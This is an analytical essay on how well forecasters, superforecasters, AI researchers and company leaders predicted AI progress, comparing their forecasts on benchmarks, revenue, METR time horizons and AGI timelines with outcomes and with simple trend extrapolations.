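The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a broader test because it covered many subjects. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts wrote down the reasons for their forecasts and tried to persuade each other. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what happened in AI.

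| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on all four questions, superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. General pessimism about technology can't explain both results.

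The tournament also compared people with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute attributes the simple rules' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result therefore supports extrapolation in general more than it supports extrapolating AI progress, where the surprises were largest.

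The tournament's long-range forecasts cannot be scored yet. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports medians of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts for an "advanced AI" that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it as a machine. Teams that expected a long wait argued that scaling up existing methods might stop working, so new breakthroughs would be needed. Others pointed to recent progress and were criticized for relying on it too much. An arrival before 2035 would fall outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

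The forecasters' answers also depended on the question. Superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Soon afterwards, many of the same people gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI to fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as profoundly.

### What AI researchers expected

The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, which also asked what share of progress had already been made, at first seemed to have an excellent record. Its 352 respondents predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school history essay. Alexander graded the predictions in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and found six dates too early and six too late. The respondents had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay.

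The forecasts in a repeat of the survey in summer 2022 were far worse. Nine milestones came earlier than the new respondents expected, eight of them outside the respondents' 90% ranges, and none came later. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five of the milestones, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years. Respondents also predicted that AI would succeed at professional poker in 2027, although a program had already done so in 2019.

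Alexander's explanation is that people pick a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of the task. They say a medium-hard problem will take about six years, whether they are asked in 2016 or 2022. If AI reaches the milestone in 2023, the 2016 forecast looks good and the 2022 forecast looks bad, although the reasoning was the same. Over the six years between the surveys, the median forecast date moved three years later, halfway between what a fixed date and a fixed wait would produce. The order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones also barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2). They were therefore poor at judging which tasks were nearly solved, whatever pace of progress they expected.

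The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of the top journals was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and their median was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this forecast with what followed. In September 2026, about 28 years before the median date, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

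AI had not yet solved any famous problems, so forecasters had no trend to extrapolate. They did have a trend for difficult problems with known answers, but Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, thought there might be a large gap between solving those and having new insights. He gave a 7% chance of a solution to a famous problem by the end of 2027. He misjudged how much progress remained after the benchmark, which no trend line covers.

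### Benchmark scores one year ahead

Forecasters did much better over a single year. Around the end of 2024, a group of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast the best scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts were mostly close to the actual scores.

Scores limited to between 0 and 100% should be extrapolated on a scale that accounts for both limits. On the log-odds scale, a score p becomes ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A score that follows a logistic curve from 0 to 100% is a straight line on this scale, so it can be extended in the same way as an exponential on a log scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 and a rise from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81, but a rise from 10% to 12% is a step of only 0.20. Todd says that he had not fully appreciated this in early 2025, which is partly why his forecasts were too low.

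| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast change in log-odds | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

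Across the four benchmarks, the median forecasts predicted about four fifths of the progress that occurred, on either scale. They were off by 10 percentage points on average, whereas a forecast of no change would have been off by 30. On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, which isn't scored as a percentage, the median forecast was 1.1 and the actual score was 1.13.

Many of these respondents were probably extrapolating. On Cybench, where the median was furthest off, Epoch AI noticed that some respondents had based their forecasts on how hard the test looked instead of on past scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median was too high, partly because respondents expected scores to rise quickly towards the top of the S-curve.

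### FrontierMath in 2026

In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel did. But the best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026.

A plain extrapolation made at the end of 2025 would have depended heavily on its starting point. The best score was 2% just before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and 24% just after. The table shows an extrapolation from each score, which counts the change from that score to 40.7% as one year's progress and continues it to September 2026.

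| Score taken as the start of 2025 | Linear extrapolation | Log-odds extrapolation | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 68% | 89% | 94% |
| 24% (after o3) | 52% | 54% | 94% |

All four figures are too low, but the one that uses log-odds and counts o3's sudden jump as part of the trend is nearly right. Treating the jump as a one-off gives a forecast 40 points too low on either scale. When the measured change is small, the choice of scale matters much less than the choice of starting point. Todd made his forecast before the end-of-2025 score was available, so the comparison isn't on equal terms, but three of the four extrapolations would have at least pointed to a majority of problems solved and the fourth to most of them.

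The panel was further off on a coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the benchmark's hardest problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025, five years early. The test then had only 15 such problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each, three in total. Forecasters therefore had very little to extrapolate from, and each additional solved problem raised the score by almost seven points. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%.

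### Revenue and the length of tasks

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by group. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. Todd estimates that the progress they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. The ranking of groups is rougher than the individual results, because he chose which forecasts to include and because company leaders' statements are harder to grade than a panel's numerical forecasts.

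The respondents in Epoch AI's analysis particularly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19 billion.

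Repeating that 4.8-fold growth from $30.4 billion would have given about $70 billion in July 2026 and $146 billion at the end of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached $100 billion in July. Superforecasters had expected those two to reach $90 billion at the end of 2026, so the extrapolation was also too low, but by less than their forecast. Todd himself forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which he thinks may prove too high.

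The panel seems to have expected growth in METR's time horizon to slow. When its spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The horizon would reach 3.7 hours if it kept doubling every 196 days, METR's average since 2019, and 5.8 hours at the rate since 2023. (METR measured both rates at 50% reliability, and the 80% horizon may grow at a different pace.) On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd had forecast 6 hours.

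Cotra's forecasts went out of date almost as quickly, although she was watching the trend closely. On 14 January 2026, her median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she set her median higher in case growth had sped up. The next month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra then raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours.

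From the five hours of January's best model, METR's three doubling times for its original tasks give these results for the end of 2026:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 17 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 47 hours |

By November, the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week, so the steepest line was the most accurate and Cotra's median was close to the middle line. Her revised guess may turn out a little high, because 40 hours at GPT-6 Astra's release, doubling every 3.6 months, would become roughly 90 hours by the end of December. Still, a quick judgement based on one new model corrected her forecast more than either of the slower trends would have.

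### Forecasts that ran too fast

The clearest overestimates concern how society and the economy would respond to AI. Epoch AI's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarised a report on Meta's abandoned plan to replace workers with AI agents, which included cutting some teams by 60%. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed in a similar way, because the job changed instead of disappearing.

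Most forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd reports that there were none. That counts in favour of their judgement, but assuming no change would have done equally well. The result also weakens the case that people simply need to be more bullish, because those most surprised by benchmark scores would have done worse if they had raised their economic forecasts to match.

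Forecasts about risks had mixed results. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to support strong conclusions.

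Many forecasters were also overconfident, whether they expected fast or slow progress. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% confidence ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the outcome, whatever it turned out to be.

### Why acceleration favours steep extrapolations

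Suppose a quantity has long doubled every seven months, but has recently doubled every four. Over the next year, it would grow by a factor of 3.3 at the older rate and 8 at the recent one. If growth follows one of these rates and a forecaster assumed the other, the forecast will be off by a factor of 2.4, too low if it assumed the older rate and too high if it assumed the recent one. A forecast of 5.1, the geometric mean of the two, would be off by a factor of about 1.6 in either case.

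In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often put his forecasts halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. The faster trend did last, which made his forecasts look too cautious. The compromise may have been reasonable at the time, because the earlier data didn't settle which trend would continue.

When growth speeds up, forecasters who extended the steepest trend score best, whether or not they had a good reason to extend it. The same method would have scored worst on hydrogen costs or fusion. The results since 2024 are also far from independent, because the same few AI models raised benchmark scores in mathematics, coding and computer use, and helped raise revenue. A dozen underestimates may therefore reflect only one or two surprises, such as how well reasoning training worked.

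In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, though those with later dates did very slightly better. This is some evidence that optimism alone did not make forecasts for 2025 more accurate.

### From a score to an arrival date

Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median forecast was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how strongly they think benchmark progress indicates progress toward human-level AI, so scoring their benchmark forecasts wouldn't show which of them is right.

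A small error in a score can also be a large error in years, or the reverse. The median expert forecast 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro for a date five years after that score was reached. A log-odds line approaches 100% but never reaches it, so someone has to decide whether 90% or 99% counts as finished. Even a finished benchmark may cover only part of the work, which is why the AI 2027 model used a list of gaps as well as RE-Bench.

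Cotra notes that people can split most long projects into shorter jobs. If AI could divide projects well enough, a horizon of about 80 hours might be sufficient for work of any length. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. Although she had sharply revised her forecast for software tasks, she left her probability that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026 at about 10%. She thought AI with a much longer horizon would still need research judgement and creativity.

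The expert panel's dates for AGI have not moved close to those of the AI companies. The spring 2026 survey defined AGI as an affordable AI that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. If most panellists come to agree before 2100 that such a system exists, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups underestimated progress on most of the benchmarks, so there is reason to suspect that their AGI dates are too late, but we can't use benchmark errors of a few years to work out how much to correct those dates.

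The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance, and the median of the five AI experts who answered was 9%.
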